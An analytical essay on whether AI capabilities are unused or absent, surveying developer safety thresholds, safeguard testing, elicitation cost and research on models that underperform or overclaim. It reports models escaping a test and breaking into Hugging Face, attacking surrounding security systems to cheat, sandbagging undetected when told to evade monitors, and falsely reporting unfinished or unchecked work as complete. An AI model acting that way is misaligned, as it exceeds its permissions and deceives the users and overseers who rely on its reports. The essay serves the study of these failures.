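OpenAI did this with a model called Astra. On 7 August 2026, it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that Astra might have reached "Critical", a level that no earlier OpenAI model had reached. OpenAI had come to this conclusion the night before, based on early test results and expert assessments. A model is at that level if it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected real systems and write working attacks on them without human help. It also qualifies if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on such a target, given only a general goal.

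OpenAI took precautions without waiting for confirmation. It isolated the environments in which it tested Astra, restricted the model's access to networks and tools, strengthened the protection of its weights and monitored all its work as an agent. It also paused internal work with Astra that did not yet meet the new security requirements.

OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed this on 1 September. Astra had scored 100% on a test of writing attacks for known flaws. The company suspected that some of the answers had been in the training data, so it built a new test from 20 serious flaws disclosed more recently. Astra did much better on this test than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and found and used two previously unknown flaws while taking it. In tests led by experts, Astra broke out of a web browser's protections and ran commands on the underlying computer.

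Waiting for proof would have left a model with these abilities under the old controls for more than three weeks, shortly after other OpenAI models had escaped from a test and broken into Hugging Face. Hacking is a special case because a test that confirms the capability also gives the model an opportunity to use it. Still, one confirmed suspicion doesn't show how many false alarms would result from acting before there is proof.

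Google DeepMind bases a threshold on the same idea. A model reaches the company's lowest level for misalignment, with no later test needed to confirm the danger, when it understands its own situation and can get around basic oversight well enough that, without safeguards, the company "cannot rule out" that the model would significantly undermine human control.

Anthropic has acted on an even earlier sign, its expectation of future progress. Its threshold for automated AI research is met if the company observes *or expects* a doubling in the pace of AI progress, plausibly because of automation. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, reports that on 10 November Anthropic declared the threshold met because of what it expected from future models. A day earlier, it had judged that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, although it called that assessment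 uncertain. Zinner points out that both judgments can be true, because the earlier one concerns a single model and the later one concerns the direction of the company's research.

A developer that follows the "cannot rule out" practice treats a capability that may be absent as if the model had it. So this view can also lead developers to treat unused and absent capabilities the same way. A developer who couldn't tell the two hacking models apart would restrict both, whereas the argument from equal outcomes would leave both unrestricted.

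### Relying on what a model tends to do

Once OpenAI had confirmed that Astra could hack, its case for the model's safety had to be that Astra wouldn't misuse the ability or that safeguards would stop the damage, rather than that Astra lacked the ability.

OpenAI relies on refusals, filters and monitoring to guard against malicious users. In its tests of prompts meant to get around the rules, Astra refused 91.5% of requests for forbidden hacking help, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also built a test, based on the Hugging Face break-in, of whether models would act without permission. It gave them extremely hard hacking tasks and a chance to cheat by attacking the surrounding security systems. GPT-5.6 Sol, running without its normal safeguards, tried this in 56% of the tests, while Astra never did.

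Astra could probably have made the attempt, given what it did to the browser, so its result is evidence about propensity. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), released with Astra on 3 September, calls alignment the "primary lever" for preventing misaligned behaviour and describes monitoring as an additional layer.

Under Anthropic's policy, a developer's case that its AI systems won't commit catastrophic sabotage may at first "rely heavily on capability limitations". As the risk becomes harder to rule out, the developer will probably need a mixture of restrictions, monitoring, capability tests and evidence that its models "lack the propensity" to deceive, manipulate or sabotage. For models at its lowest misalignment level, Google DeepMind likewise allows a finding that the model is very unlikely to have the propensities needed for serious harm.

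Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) is an example of such a case. Its first claim is that the company's models are *unlikely* to have strong abilities to act covertly. Several other claims are about the models' dispositions, including one that they are *very* unlikely to have severe misalignment that appears across many situations and that Anthropic has failed to notice. Anthropic is thus more confident about its models' dispositions than about their lack of strong covert abilities. The limitations it lists include that the models may have stronger covert abilities, and may recognise tests more often, than it believes.

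Developers now base some safety claims on a model's disposition, at least partly because they can't show that the model lacks the dangerous capability. For models below the thresholds, they still rely mainly on arguments from inability.

Evidence about a model's disposition can also be unreliable. When OpenAI pushed Astra to evade its monitors, the model was able to underperform on tests without being detected. A low score from Astra is therefore weaker evidence of inability than the same score from a model that couldn't hide what it was doing. Good behaviour in a test is also weaker evidence of how a model will behave elsewhere if it may have recognised that it was being tested. OpenAI says these findings come largely from tests in which it told Astra to evade monitoring, and that Astra otherwise breaks security restrictions less often than its predecessor.

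Anyone who claims that a model lacks the propensity to do harm is predicting that its dangerous capability will stay unused. People who think that having the capability matters can therefore end up relying on non-use too. Unlike people who look only at behaviour in deployment, they want evidence that the capability will stay unused when someone puts the model under pressure.

### Testing before and after safeguards

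If a model passes a test with its safeguards on, the result doesn't show how much the safeguards contributed. *Mind the Mitigation Gap* (Bowen, Dombrowski et al., 2025) therefore argues that developers should test every model both before and after adding safeguards. The first test measures what an attacker would gain by getting past the safeguards, and the second measures how well the safeguards resist attack.

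Bowen and colleagues, writing for the research organisation FAR.AI, tried the idea on four models already on the market. They had no access to versions without safeguards, so they estimated capability with questions about potentially dangerous chemistry that were harmless enough for the models to answer. Then they rewrote the questions as requests that someone building a chemical weapon might make, and counted how often each model complied.

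| Model | Correct answers on chemistry questions | Compliance with dangerous requests |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 70–75% | 50% |
| o1 | 70–75% | Below 15% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 55% | Below 15% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 45% | Below 15% |

Both the chemistry questions and the dangerous requests were needed to tell the three models apart. GPT-4o and o1 scored similarly on the chemistry questions, but GPT-4o complied with dangerous requests more than three times as often. o1 and Gemini 1.5 Pro complied at similar rates, but o1 knew much more chemistry. These two resemble the two hacking models in that both mostly withhold dangerous help, but a thief who removed the refusals would gain more from o1.

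Bowen and colleagues set thresholds of 60% for knowledge and 20% for compliance, and stressed that both figures were arbitrary. By those thresholds, GPT-4o needed stronger safeguards. o1 looked safe as a hosted service, provided OpenAI kept the weights secure, while the other two models might be safe even with wider access. Gemini 1.5 Pro, one of those two, fell below the knowledge threshold but still answered 45% of the questions correctly. All four models are old, and answering chemistry questions falls far short of making a weapon, so the results illustrate a method and are not a safety assessment.

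At the time, most developers reported only one kind of test. Anthropic had reported tests of model versions that seldom refused requests, and Google had reported only tests with safeguards on. OpenAI had published both kinds for o1.

Under the European Commission's code, a developer must now report the risk with safeguards in place alongside the risk from the model "fully elicited", meaning after a serious effort to draw out everything it can do. Testers must match the skill of the attackers in the scenario they are assessing. With some exceptions, outside evaluators also get access to the model version with the fewest safeguards.

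### Dangerous capabilities that are also useful

A natural objection is that these rules penalize models for skills that useful work requires. A security team has to find flaws in its network before it can repair them, and this takes much the same skill as breaking in. Toxicologists need to know which chemicals are poisonous. OpenAI's framework describes the biological and chemical capabilities it tracks as also "unlocking discoveries". A rule against possessing dangerous capabilities would rule out a good deal of work in medicine and computer security.

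The usual reply is that reaching a threshold triggers safeguards rather than a ban. OpenAI released Astra two days after announcing that the model had reached the Critical level. It first limited the most advanced hacking functions to a small group of testers, with wider access for defenders to follow. Anthropic exempts some trusted users from its filters. The European code encourages developers to find ways to reduce biological risks without unduly reducing useful biomedical capabilities, and notes that this takes more work than a blunt restriction.

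This answers the objection that the view amounts to prohibition, but safeguards can still disrupt legitimate work. OpenAI warned that Astra's extra checks would sometimes slow or stop such work, including defensive security work and tasks with no obvious connection to security. A model without the dangerous capability wouldn't need those checks, but it also couldn't help users find flaws. Whether the protection justifies the disruption depends on the capability and on how likely the harm is. Google DeepMind, for instance, recommends only moderately strict protection for the weights of models that greatly assist hacking, because defenders can automate their work too and stricter security would slow innovation.

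The reply is weaker for developers who want to release downloadable models. Vetting and monitoring don't cover private copies, so if such a model reaches a threshold, withholding the weights may be the only dependable safeguard. For a company that offers only downloadable models, this comes close to a ban. Google DeepMind's framework, however, allows Google DeepMind to release the weights of a model above a threshold if it judges that the benefits outweigh the risks.

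## The view that an unused useful capability is a failure of alignment, not of skill

Thresholds for dangerous capabilities don't help with the informed pharmacy assistant, which does harm by leaving a useful capability unused. Many AI researchers would call its silence about carbamazepine a failure of *alignment*, because it could have given the warning the customer wanted but gave something else. They would call the uninformed assistant merely incompetent. People who make this distinction think the two faults have different causes, and they usually find the failure of alignment more worrying.

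### The Codex definition

Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021) made the distinction testable in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, which introduced Codex, an OpenAI language model with further training on public Python code. They first define a system informally as misaligned if we want it to do some task and it is "capable" of the task but "chooses" not to do it. If it lacks the ability, it is just incompetent. They use quotation marks because it is unclear whether a model like Codex has intentions at all. An appendix therefore replaces these words with conditions that an experimenter can check.

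A model counts as capable of a task X if it has the capacity to do X, even if that capacity is latent. Either of these is enough to establish it:

- Someone can get the model to do X by prompt engineering, by fine-tuning it on much less data than its original training used, by "model surgery" on the network itself, or by some other technique that draws on latent capabilities and doesn't add new ones.
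- There is another task Y that the model could not do without doing X, and the model is capable of Y.

A model is then *intent misaligned* if it outputs B in a case where the user would prefer A, and it meets two conditions:

- (a) It is capable of outputting A instead.
- (b) It is capable of telling situations where the user wants A from situations where the user wants B.

In the pharmacy, A is an answer with the warning and B is an answer without it. The informed assistant meets condition (a), since it gave the fact when asked directly. It very probably meets (b) too, because a model that can discuss drug interactions can surely tell that a patient would want to hear about one that affects her. The uninformed assistant fails (a). When nobody has asked the direct question, a second task can show that an assistant meets (a). For example, an assistant that can pick out from a list every patient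 whose medicines make the pill unreliable must be able to recognise the carbamazepine interaction.

Condition (b) excuses honest misunderstanding. If a model can't tell what the user wants, giving the wrong thing is a lack of skill.

Under this definition, a model that could write an attack on a hospital but declines is misaligned with the user who asked for it, because the user wants A and the model gives B. Most people would want the model to be misaligned in this case. So we can't use the definition to identify which unused capabilities are faults until someone decides whose wishes count.

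### The experiment with buggy code

Codex had learned to continue text as its training data would. Chen and colleagues therefore predicted that it would follow confused code with more confused code, even when it could write better code.

They tested this on 158 short programming problems, each with a description and automatic tests. For 30 of the problems, they wrote a solution with a subtle bug, such as a loop that stops one step early. Codex models of several sizes then attempted all 158 problems after seeing three worked examples with correct solutions, three with buggy solutions, or no examples. Some prompts also included an instruction to write correct code regardless of bugs in the earlier code.

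The models wrote worse code after the buggy examples than after the correct ones, and the gap grew with model size. The instruction helped a little but didn't close the gap. Even with no examples, the models wrote significantly worse code than after correct ones.

The larger models were much better at programming to begin with. On the full set of 164 problems, a Codex model with 12 billion weights solved 28.8% at the first attempt, while one with 300 million solved 13.2%. So the more skilled models left more of their skill unused when the prompt was buggy. They didn't necessarily write more bugs than the small models, since a large model could lose more from a buggy prompt and still perform better.

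The argument for misalignment could fail in two places. First, the buggy examples might have been so unfamiliar that the models weren't capable of writing good code after seeing them. Chen and colleagues thought this unlikely to matter much, since public code is full of similar bugs. Second, for condition (b), they assumed that someone could easily fine-tune the model to detect the instruction to write correct code, which is plausible but which they didn't demonstrate.

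Current assistants get a lot of training in following instructions, so this failure is mostly of historical interest. But that training can also direct a model's abilities at the wrong thing.

### Models that stop early and oversell their work

The most detailed complaint of this kind is Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*, which the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt published in April 2026. It draws mainly on his own work with two Anthropic models, Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6, which he often left to run for long periods on large, difficult tasks. The models stopped early but reported that the work was finished, and they played down problems. On conceptual and writing tasks that no program could grade, they hardly seemed to try.

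In one case Greenblatt asked Opus 4.5 to convert a program so that it could pause and switch between jobs, and to test the result. The model wrote new versions of most of the functions but left the program running on the old ones, and it didn't test anything. The existing tests passed because the code they checked hadn't changed. In its report, the model described the old code as a way to keep the program compatible. When Greenblatt asked whether it had made the conversion, it said it hadn't.

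Other cases were similar. A model ran a script to set up some computers, saw error messages, and reported that the job was done. Another model built a set of multi-step questions whose wording gave away the answer to one of the steps. It presented a sample neatly when asked for one and didn't mention the flaw, but named it immediately when asked if there were any issues.

Greenblatt's follow-up questions serve the same purpose as the pharmacist's question about carbamazepine. If a model admits as soon as it is asked that it hasn't finished, it could have written an honest report in the first place, but this doesn't show that it could have done the missing work. Better evidence for that is that Greenblatt got much more complete work from the same models by making them go through a checklist and having other models review the result. Even then, the models doing the work invented excuses for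 stopping, such as time limits that didn't exist.

*Under-elicitation* means getting less from a model than it can do, and Greenblatt attributes this instance of it to misalignment. He guesses that the cause lies in reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for outputs a grader scores highly. When a task is hard to check, the grader may reward work that only looks complete. A model that skips the tricky part without saying so can then score better than one that attempts it and visibly fails. He calls the resulting tendency "apparent-success-seeking". On this account, the model has the ability, but training has taught it to use that ability to appear successful.

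He suspects a jumble of habits and motivated reasoning, not plotting by the models. *Models may behave differently in graded episodes* goes further, arguing that the failures look like reflexes. A model pursuing approval ought to lose its motive when there is evidence that the user dislikes the behaviour, yet the behaviour continues. If that is right, "aimed at the wrong thing" is a loose description of a set of bad habits, though the capability goes unused either way.

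Greenblatt worries mainly about AI safety research, where good work is hard to recognise. If models use little of their ability on it, a company needs a more capable model, which is also more dangerous, to get the same amount of useful research.

He admits that for many of his examples it isn't clear how much is misalignment and how much is lack of skill. Models often relaxed the constraints of a hard task until the result was worthless, sometimes without mentioning it. He attributes this partly to the models not understanding the task and partly to their not bothering to check. They also avoided testing their programs from start to finish, which might just be poor judgement about software. His tasks were unusually hard, and he expects people who work closely with a model on ordinary programming to see less of this.

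He gave about a 70% chance that within a year the problem would be much smaller, or at least no longer among the main obstacles to using the models, and about a 45% chance that it would be almost gone. Both forecasts run to April 2027 and are for tasks as hard for the models of 2027 as his tasks were for the models of 2026. He thought similar failures were very likely to persist on work so hard to judge that experts often disagree about it.

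### Evidence from newer models

By September there was a test of newer models that didn't depend on one person's experience. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) asked twelve models to review sets of files, for example to check a payments service before its release. Each set was small enough for the model to take in at once. The researchers asked each agent to say how it had scoped its review, and logged which files it opened. The standard was lenient, since reading one line of a file counted as having touched it.

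The agents touched every file in only 32.1% of 1,140 runs. In the rest, some admitted they hadn't, some didn't mention it, and some claimed to have read everything.

| Model | Touched every file | Admitted the gap | Did not mention it | Falsely claimed a full review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 47% | 13% | 1% | 39% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 39% | 25% | 0% | 36% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 41% | 3% | 22% | 34% |
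| Grok-4.6 | 18% | 20% | 54% | 8% |
| All twelve models | 32.1% | 13.3% | 18.7% | 35.9% |

This is hard to attribute to missing skill, because these models can open files and had a record of which ones they had opened. Skipping files isn't necessarily a fault, since a good reviewer may search selectively, but falsely claiming to have read them is. Smyth and colleagues had planted defects in the files, and agents that falsely claimed a full review missed them at about 1.8 times the rate of agents that touched every file.

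The same problem appears in ordinary use. Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, checked 435 reports from real programming sessions against the records of the work and found that 37.24% contained at least one false or unsupported claim. In a separate set of claims that agents had withdrawn when users challenged them, 69.3% overstated success. One agent said that its change would create some missing database tables. It looked again only after the user restarted the server and got the same errors, and it then found that its code threw away every command it was supposed to run. The agent could find the fault but hadn't checked before reporting success.

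Digital Applied (2026), a company blog that summarises Anthropic's documentation, gives the rate of dishonest summaries of coding work as 4.6% for Claude Fable 5, against 65.2% for the older Sonnet 4.6. Anthropic rated the misaligned behaviour of Claude Mythos 5, which is the same underlying model as Fable 5, as low and similar to Opus 4.8's. Yet *Mythos 5 Failure Log* (2026), which covers Anthropic's review of 886 internal sessions, lists failures of diligence and honesty, including skipped checks that would have taken almost no effort.

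Fable 5 did well on the developer's honesty test and badly on the file reviews. The two measure different things, so the results don't contradict each other. Greenblatt had warned in April that companies improve results on the measures they have, and that the improvement may not carry over to harder and less typical work. Fable 5's results are what one would expect if he is right.

### Why a wrong aim may be worse than a missing skill

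Ozy Brennan's essay *AI incompetence often comes from misalignment* explains the difference with a military drone that shoots a child. The drone may be unable to aim properly or to interpret its camera images. Or it may have learned to shoot people in hats, because all the soldiers in its training data wore hats and none of the civilians did, and the child was wearing one. Brennan thinks the drone that can't aim is much safer, because it kills people only by coincidence.

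Suppose one drone fires 100 shots at soldiers. If its accuracy rises from 80% to 99%, its stray shots fall from 20 to one. Now suppose the other drone fires 10 of its 100 shots at civilians in hats. At 80% accuracy it hits eight of them, and at 99% it hits nearly all ten. Better aim also reduces its stray shots, so it might harm fewer bystanders overall. But better aim won't stop it from shooting at civilians in hats, and makes each of those shots more likely to kill.

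Someone who mistakes a language model's wrong aim for a missing skill will therefore underestimate the model and choose the wrong remedy. If the pharmacy replaces its uninformed assistant with a more knowledgeable model, it may get the warning. But if the assistant has learned to write answers customers like, a more knowledgeable replacement may write a more persuasive answer that still leaves the warning out. Greenblatt similarly reports that, in his experience, models are getting better at making their work look good faster than they are getting better at doing it. Brennan adds that a capable system might act to protect its aim, for instance by behaving well while its developers are trying to correct it.

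The argument doesn't show that every failure of this kind gets worse as skill increases. Companies have a strong incentive to fix faults that annoy their customers, and Greenblatt himself forecasts good odds of a large improvement. The danger is greatest with faults that are hard to notice.

Brennan's essay uses the word "misalignment" broadly enough to include made-up answers, on the grounds that training rewards guessing and a model is able to say that it doesn't know. One reader commented that this definition would cover any deviation from ideal behaviour, including an ordinary bug in old-fashioned software. The reader thought the concept was worth having only because it identified the new danger of machines that behave as if they were hostile.

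The Codex definition is narrower than Brennan's usage because it requires evidence that the model could have done better and could have recognized what the user wanted. An ordinary program with a bug usually meets neither condition. But the definition doesn't require hostility, so it covers many failures that are merely annoying. Calling those "misalignment" can make them sound more sinister than they are.

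### Whether reliability is a capability

In *Six Thoughts On AI Safety* (2025), the computer scientist Boaz Barak treats safety and alignment as AI capabilities and rejects a sharp line between alignment and skill. He writes that these capabilities become more important as people use AI for higher-stakes tasks.

In the comments on *Six Thoughts on AI Safety*, a reader objected that in the usual terminology alignment concerns propensity, not capability. Barak replied that being able to design a chemical weapon with a probability of at least 50% is a capability, and so is following an instruction never to design one with a probability of at least 99.999%. The reader answered that following the instruction also takes a propensity. Intelligent people can refrain from armed robbery, yet some commit it after being told not to, and it would be strange to say that they lacked the ability to obey.

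Barak's point is strongest for long runs of work. A typist who can spell every word in a book may still be unable to type the whole book without a mistake. If a model handles each request correctly 99.9% of the time, its chance of handling 1,000 requests without a mistake is 0.999^1000, or about 37%. At 99.999% per request, the chance is about 99%. Getting from the first rate to the second may take better attention, checking and recognition of disguised requests, all of which are skills. Barak's essay compares this with commercial aviation, which took decades to reach a rate of about one fatal accident in 16 million flights, even though pilots presumably always wanted to land safely.

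For a single lapse, the reader's distinction still helps. Suppose a model has given someone instructions for a chemical weapon. An investigator can show it the request again and ask what the request was for. If the model still can't recognise the purpose, it lacked a skill, and the lapse would count as incompetence under the Codex definition because the model fails condition (b). If it recognises the purpose easily, more skill at recognising weapons probably wouldn't have prevented the lapse. Barak is therefore right that some of what people call alignment will improve as models become more capable, but his examples don't show that all of it will.

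### Errors that are merely inconsistent

A model can also fail without having a wrong aim or lacking the skill. Codex solved 28.8% of its problems with one attempt at each, and 70.2% when it had 100 attempts at each and only one had to be correct. It could evidently solve many problems that it usually didn't. Its results varied between attempts, and it would be odd to say that it chose to fail on the bad ones.

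Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, measured how much of a model's error is of this kind. They gave a model the same question at least 30 times, in most of their tests, and divided its error into two parts:

Error = Bias² + Variance

Bias is how far the model's average answer lies from the right one, and variance is how much its answers scatter around that average. They call the share of the error that comes from variance *error-incoherence*. It ranges from 0, when the model always makes the same mistake, to 1, when its mistakes have no consistent direction.

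The pharmacy gives a simple case. Score an answer 1 if it contains the warning and 0 if it doesn't, and suppose that an assistant warns with probability p. Its average score is p and the right score is 1, so:

- Error = 1 − p
- Bias² = (1 − p)²
- Variance = p(1 − p)

Dividing the variance by the error gives an incoherence of p. An assistant that never warns scores 0, and one that warns nine times in ten scores 0.9. A high score can therefore accompany a low error rate, because incoherence measures the share of the error that comes from variance, not the amount of error. Hägele and colleagues used this squared version for programming tasks, where a program passes or fails each test, and a related formula based on probabilities for multiple-choice questions.

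Hägele and colleagues tested models from the summer of 2025, including Claude Sonnet 4 and OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, on science questions, safety questions and software repairs. The longer the models reasoned or the more actions they took, the more incoherent their errors became. Harder questions call for more reasoning, which could explain the pattern, so the researchers also compared long and short answers to the same question. The longer answers were about as accurate as the shorter ones, but their errors were substantially more incoherent.

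Model size had a less regular effect. In the Qwen3 family, larger models made more consistent errors on easy questions and less consistent errors on the hardest ones, although the trend on the hardest questions was noisy. In a separate experiment, small networks learned to imitate a procedure that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical surface. As the networks got larger, bias fell much faster than variance, meaning that they learned to aim for the right point faster than they learned to move towards it consistently.

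Averaging several answers reduced the variance in proportion to their number, but an agent often can't repeat an action and average the results. Hägele and colleagues therefore expect future failures to look more like industrial accidents than the pursuit of a wrong goal. Their example is an AI that intends to run a nuclear power plant but gets distracted reading French poetry.

This is a difficulty for anyone who attributes every failure to either a wrong aim or a missing skill. But the split between bias and variance can't replace that distinction. Neither of the pharmacy's two assistants ever warns the customer, so the error of each is pure bias, although only one of them is ignorant. Hägele and colleagues associate bias with misalignment, but consistent ignorance also produces bias.

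Their tasks also had clear right answers. They further divide bias into two gaps, one between a model's behaviour and its training objective, and one between that objective and what its developers wanted. They believe the second gap was negligible in their tasks, but worry that it would dominate wherever developers specify the objective badly. Greenblatt describes that situation, in which graders reward work for looking finished.

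His models' errors are also mostly in one direction. If the models were only inconsistent, some of their reports would be too modest, but he almost never sees a model say that it may have done a bad job. In the file reviews by Smyth and colleagues, the same model would touch every file in one run and skip some in the next, so inconsistency may explain part of the skipping. It doesn't explain why, in four out of five incomplete reviews, the model either claimed the review was complete or didn't mention the gap.

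## The view that unused and absent differ only by degree

Before calling a failure misalignment, someone has to establish that the model could have done better, and that question doesn't always have a yes-or-no answer. Suppose a developer trains a model never to attempt an attack on a hospital's network, whatever the prompt or settings, but the model keeps everything it learned about networks and programming. It is unclear whether that model still has the capability to write such an attack.

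One response is to treat "unused" and "absent" as two ends of a scale instead of answering yes or no. A capability's place on the scale would then depend on how hard it is to elicit from the model.

### An ability that its owner can't try to use

In 1968, the philosopher Keith Lehrer raised the same problem for people. In his example, someone offers him a bowl of small red sweets, but he has a pathological aversion to them. He would succeed in taking one if he chose to, since nothing is wrong with his arm. But the aversion stops him from ever choosing to, so he can't take one. The conditional analysis, on which people can do whatever they would do if they tried, wrongly implies that he can.

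The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy considers two solutions and finds neither convincing. One is to say that Lehrer lacks only a psychological ability, but the ordinary idea of being able to do something seems to include psychological as well as physical ability. The other, from Donald Davidson, replaces trying with having desires and beliefs that favour the action. The same problem recurs because the aversion also stops Lehrer from having the desire.

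Harding and Sharadin recognise that a model with perfect refusal training would be a case of this kind. If its output were directed at writing the attack, the attack would presumably work, so the model has the capability by their definition. Yet they expect we would want to say the training had removed it. They aren't sure that "if it tried, it would succeed" is definitely true or false of such a model, because "trying" means so little in their account.

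One possible repair comes from the philosopher Matthew Mandelkern and colleagues. On their account, a person can do something if some action is *practically available* to her and trying that action would lead her to do the thing. For example, a dancer might flail whenever she tries to dance, because trying makes her nervous. If she can try to follow her partner, and dances well when she does, she is able to dance. Lehrer has no practically available action that would lead him to take the red sweet if he tried it.

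The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy replies that this leaves the main point unexplained, which is why choosing a red sweet is available to most people but not to Lehrer. That is hard to explain without using the idea of ability again.

Harding and Sharadin measure availability in a language model by adding up the probabilities of all the outputs that would count as doing the action, given a particular prompt and settings. Availability then comes in degrees. If a model makes a genuine attempt at the attack once in 1,000 requests, a persistent user will need about 1,000 requests on average to get one. If the chance is one in 10^30, the user will in practice never see an attempt. Language models normally give every possible next piece of text a probability above zero, so even very thorough refusal training would leave a tiny probability rather than exactly zero.

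Unused and absent capabilities can't differ only in probability, though, because a program that prints random words also has some tiny chance of printing the attack. A new prompt or a little training might raise the refusing model's chance enormously, but nothing short of replacing the random program would raise its chance.

### The cost of getting a capability out

Harding and Sharadin suggest a better measure in a footnote. They regard fine-tuning as making a new model, and think it differs from training only in amount. Still, if a model learns to do something with very little compute compared with its original training, they take this as indirect evidence that the model already had the ability. The compute required might therefore indicate how hard the ability is to reach. They leave this idea for future work, and they don't claim that having a capability just means needing little compute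 to elicit it.

*Elicitation cost* is the least data, computing, skill and time that a given actor needs to get reliable performance from a model. The capability is absent for that actor when eliciting it would take nearly as much as training a new model or getting the same result elsewhere.

The definition has to name an actor because people differ in what they know and own. Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024), in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, likewise describe a capability as hidden from a particular party, such as an auditor who doesn't know the prompt that brings it out. They exclude prompts that supply the capability themselves. For example, a prompt may ask a model to imitate a professional translator, but it may not include a French–English dictionary. Someone who thinks in terms of the resources needed to bring out a capability doesn't need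 this distinction and can count the dictionary as one of those resources.

Suppose three models all fail to write a working attack on the hospital. The first would succeed after fine-tuning on ten worked examples, the second would need ten thousand, and the third would need full retraining, which costs $50 million. An expert charges $200 to write each example. The computing for fine-tuning costs $5,000 for ten thousand examples and almost nothing for ten. A criminal gang would have to buy the examples, while an intelligence agency already has ten thousand on file. Either could instead pay a hacker $100,000 for the attack.

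| Cost to | Ten-example model | Ten-thousand-example model | Full-retraining model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Criminal gang | $2,000 | About $2 million | $50 million |
| Intelligence agency | Almost nothing | $5,000 | $50 million |

Both actors can easily use the ten-example model, and neither has any use for the model that needs retraining. The agency would fine-tune the ten-thousand-example model, but the gang would ignore it and use the hacker instead. If the agency's file leaked, that model would immediately become dangerous in the gang's hands, even though the model itself hadn't changed. A customer who can only chat with a hosted model can't fine-tune any of them, but she might still get the attack from the ten-example model if the examples also work in a prompt.

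The figures also show a weakness in the definition, which compares the cost of elicitation with both the cost of retraining and the price of alternatives. For the gang, $2 million is 20 times the hacker's fee but only 4% of the cost of retraining. The model probably has much of what the attack requires, and the gang merely has no reason to pay for the rest. Similarly, someone with a calculator never needs a language model to add two numbers, but that doesn't mean the model can't add. It is better to keep the two comparisons separate, because the cost of retraining is evidence about the model itself, while the price of alternatives affects whether anyone would bother to use it.

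### Partly present capabilities

A capability can be absent from a model, partly present or robustly present. For example, a model might add whole numbers reliably but make mistakes with decimals. A list of the inputs on which it succeeds is then more informative than the effort needed to elicit the capability, which measures only how far the model is from full reliability.

Marosi and Antal (2026), in *General progress substitutes for specific training data in language models*, created a partly present skill in models that predict chess moves. A player whose king is in check has to escape from it. They left these escapes in the games that the models read, but never trained the models to predict them. One such model didn't learn that it had to escape. It put about half of its probability on moves that were illegal only because the king was in check, compared with 2% for a normally trained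 model. But it did learn to choose well among escapes. When several were legal, the one it rated highest was the move actually played in 64% of positions, compared with 68% for the normally trained model and 30% by chance.

Another approach is to look inside the network for a *circuit*, a part that carries out a particular computation. We could say that a model has a capability whenever it contains a circuit that can perform the task, even if the circuit is never active. This settles the puzzle about perfect refusal training. If the circuit for writing attacks is still there, so is the capability, regardless of who is asking or what resources they have. Developers could also use this approach to learn what fine-tuning might bring back. Researchers have traced circuits for some specific skills, but technical problems limit the method's use as a general test.

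Checking whether a model has a circuit for a capability can also lead to a different conclusion from measuring how much training it needs to gain that capability. Marosi and Antal trained another model on molecules written as strings of characters, in which a digit marks where a ring of atoms closes. They never trained it to predict those digits, and it gave the correct one a probability of 0.0004. When they included the digits in training, the probability rose to 0.36 after only two updates to the model's weights. The model may have had no working circuit for closing rings before those updates, but it was very close to acquiring one.

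### Two groups or a continuous scale

If unused and absent capabilities differed in kind, we might expect elicitation costs to fall into two separate groups. Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, developed a way to check. They measure how much a model takes from its training examples that also helps it with new ones:

EDL = the sum, over all examples, of (L before training on that example − L after all training)

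EDL stands for excess description length. L is the model's prediction error in bits, which for the final model is its average error on new questions. Suppose every question has a yes-or-no answer and a model starts by guessing, which gives an error of 1 bit per question. If it guesses on three examples and answers perfectly from then on, it has absorbed 3 bits, and if it guesses on 3,000 examples first, it has absorbed 3,000. When the answers are random, the model absorbs close to zero bits however long training lasts, because nothing it learns carries over to new questions.

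*Bits That Count* (2026) used this measure on several families of models and found that eliciting a capability took orders of magnitude less information than teaching one to a comparable level. In many cases, a few bits from a single example brought out a large share of a model's best performance. Donoway and colleagues think a gap of this size suggests a fundamental distinction between the two.

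But they also report that after a model learned a related skill, a task that had required teaching began to look like one that required only elicitation, and the information thresholds fell by a factor of 10 to 100. The measure also depends on the training method and doesn't show how a model improved. A wide gap between two sets of tasks might only mean that the researchers chose tasks near the two ends of the scale.

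*Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* (2025) found that performance rises smoothly with the number of weights trained. Training 10 to 100 randomly chosen weights closed up to half of the performance gap between an untuned model and a fully fine-tuned one, and training thousands to tens of thousands closed 95% of it. This shows that access to a capability can improve gradually, but the models presumably had these capabilities already, so it doesn't show a gradual path from having a capability to lacking it.

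The chess models are better evidence on that point, because nobody had trained them to escape from check. Marosi and Antal restored the missing training at different stages of the models' progress and compared the data required with the amount a new model would need. If a model's general play had only just reached the level at which a normally trained model masters checks, it needed about 30% as much data as a new model. The most advanced models needed at most 0.10–0.78%, or 3.1–7.5% counting a warm-up that contained none of the missing material. Between those stages, the data required fell steadily as general play improved, with no obvious point at which an absent skill became an unused one.

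The reduction in training data was fairly specific to chess. Marosi and Antal also scrambled the labels on the escaping moves to create an arbitrary rule that was just as hard for a new model to learn. The models that already played chess needed 2.4 to 16 times as much data for the scrambled rule as for the real one. This supports the idea of a continuous scale, but it weakens Harding and Sharadin's inference that a model already has an ability if it needs little training to show it. A model can need little training because it has learned most of what a skill requires, even if it never had the skill.

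### When the system itself can use the capability

Greenblatt and colleagues trained models to imitate a weaker model unless the prompt contained a password. Typing the password was enough to get full performance. Without it, one good demonstration was often enough to recover most of the performance on tasks with long answers, while multiple-choice questions took a few hundred demonstrations. Elicitation was less reliable without good demonstrations, which could be unavailable if a model's hidden skill exceeded that of the people demonstrating it.

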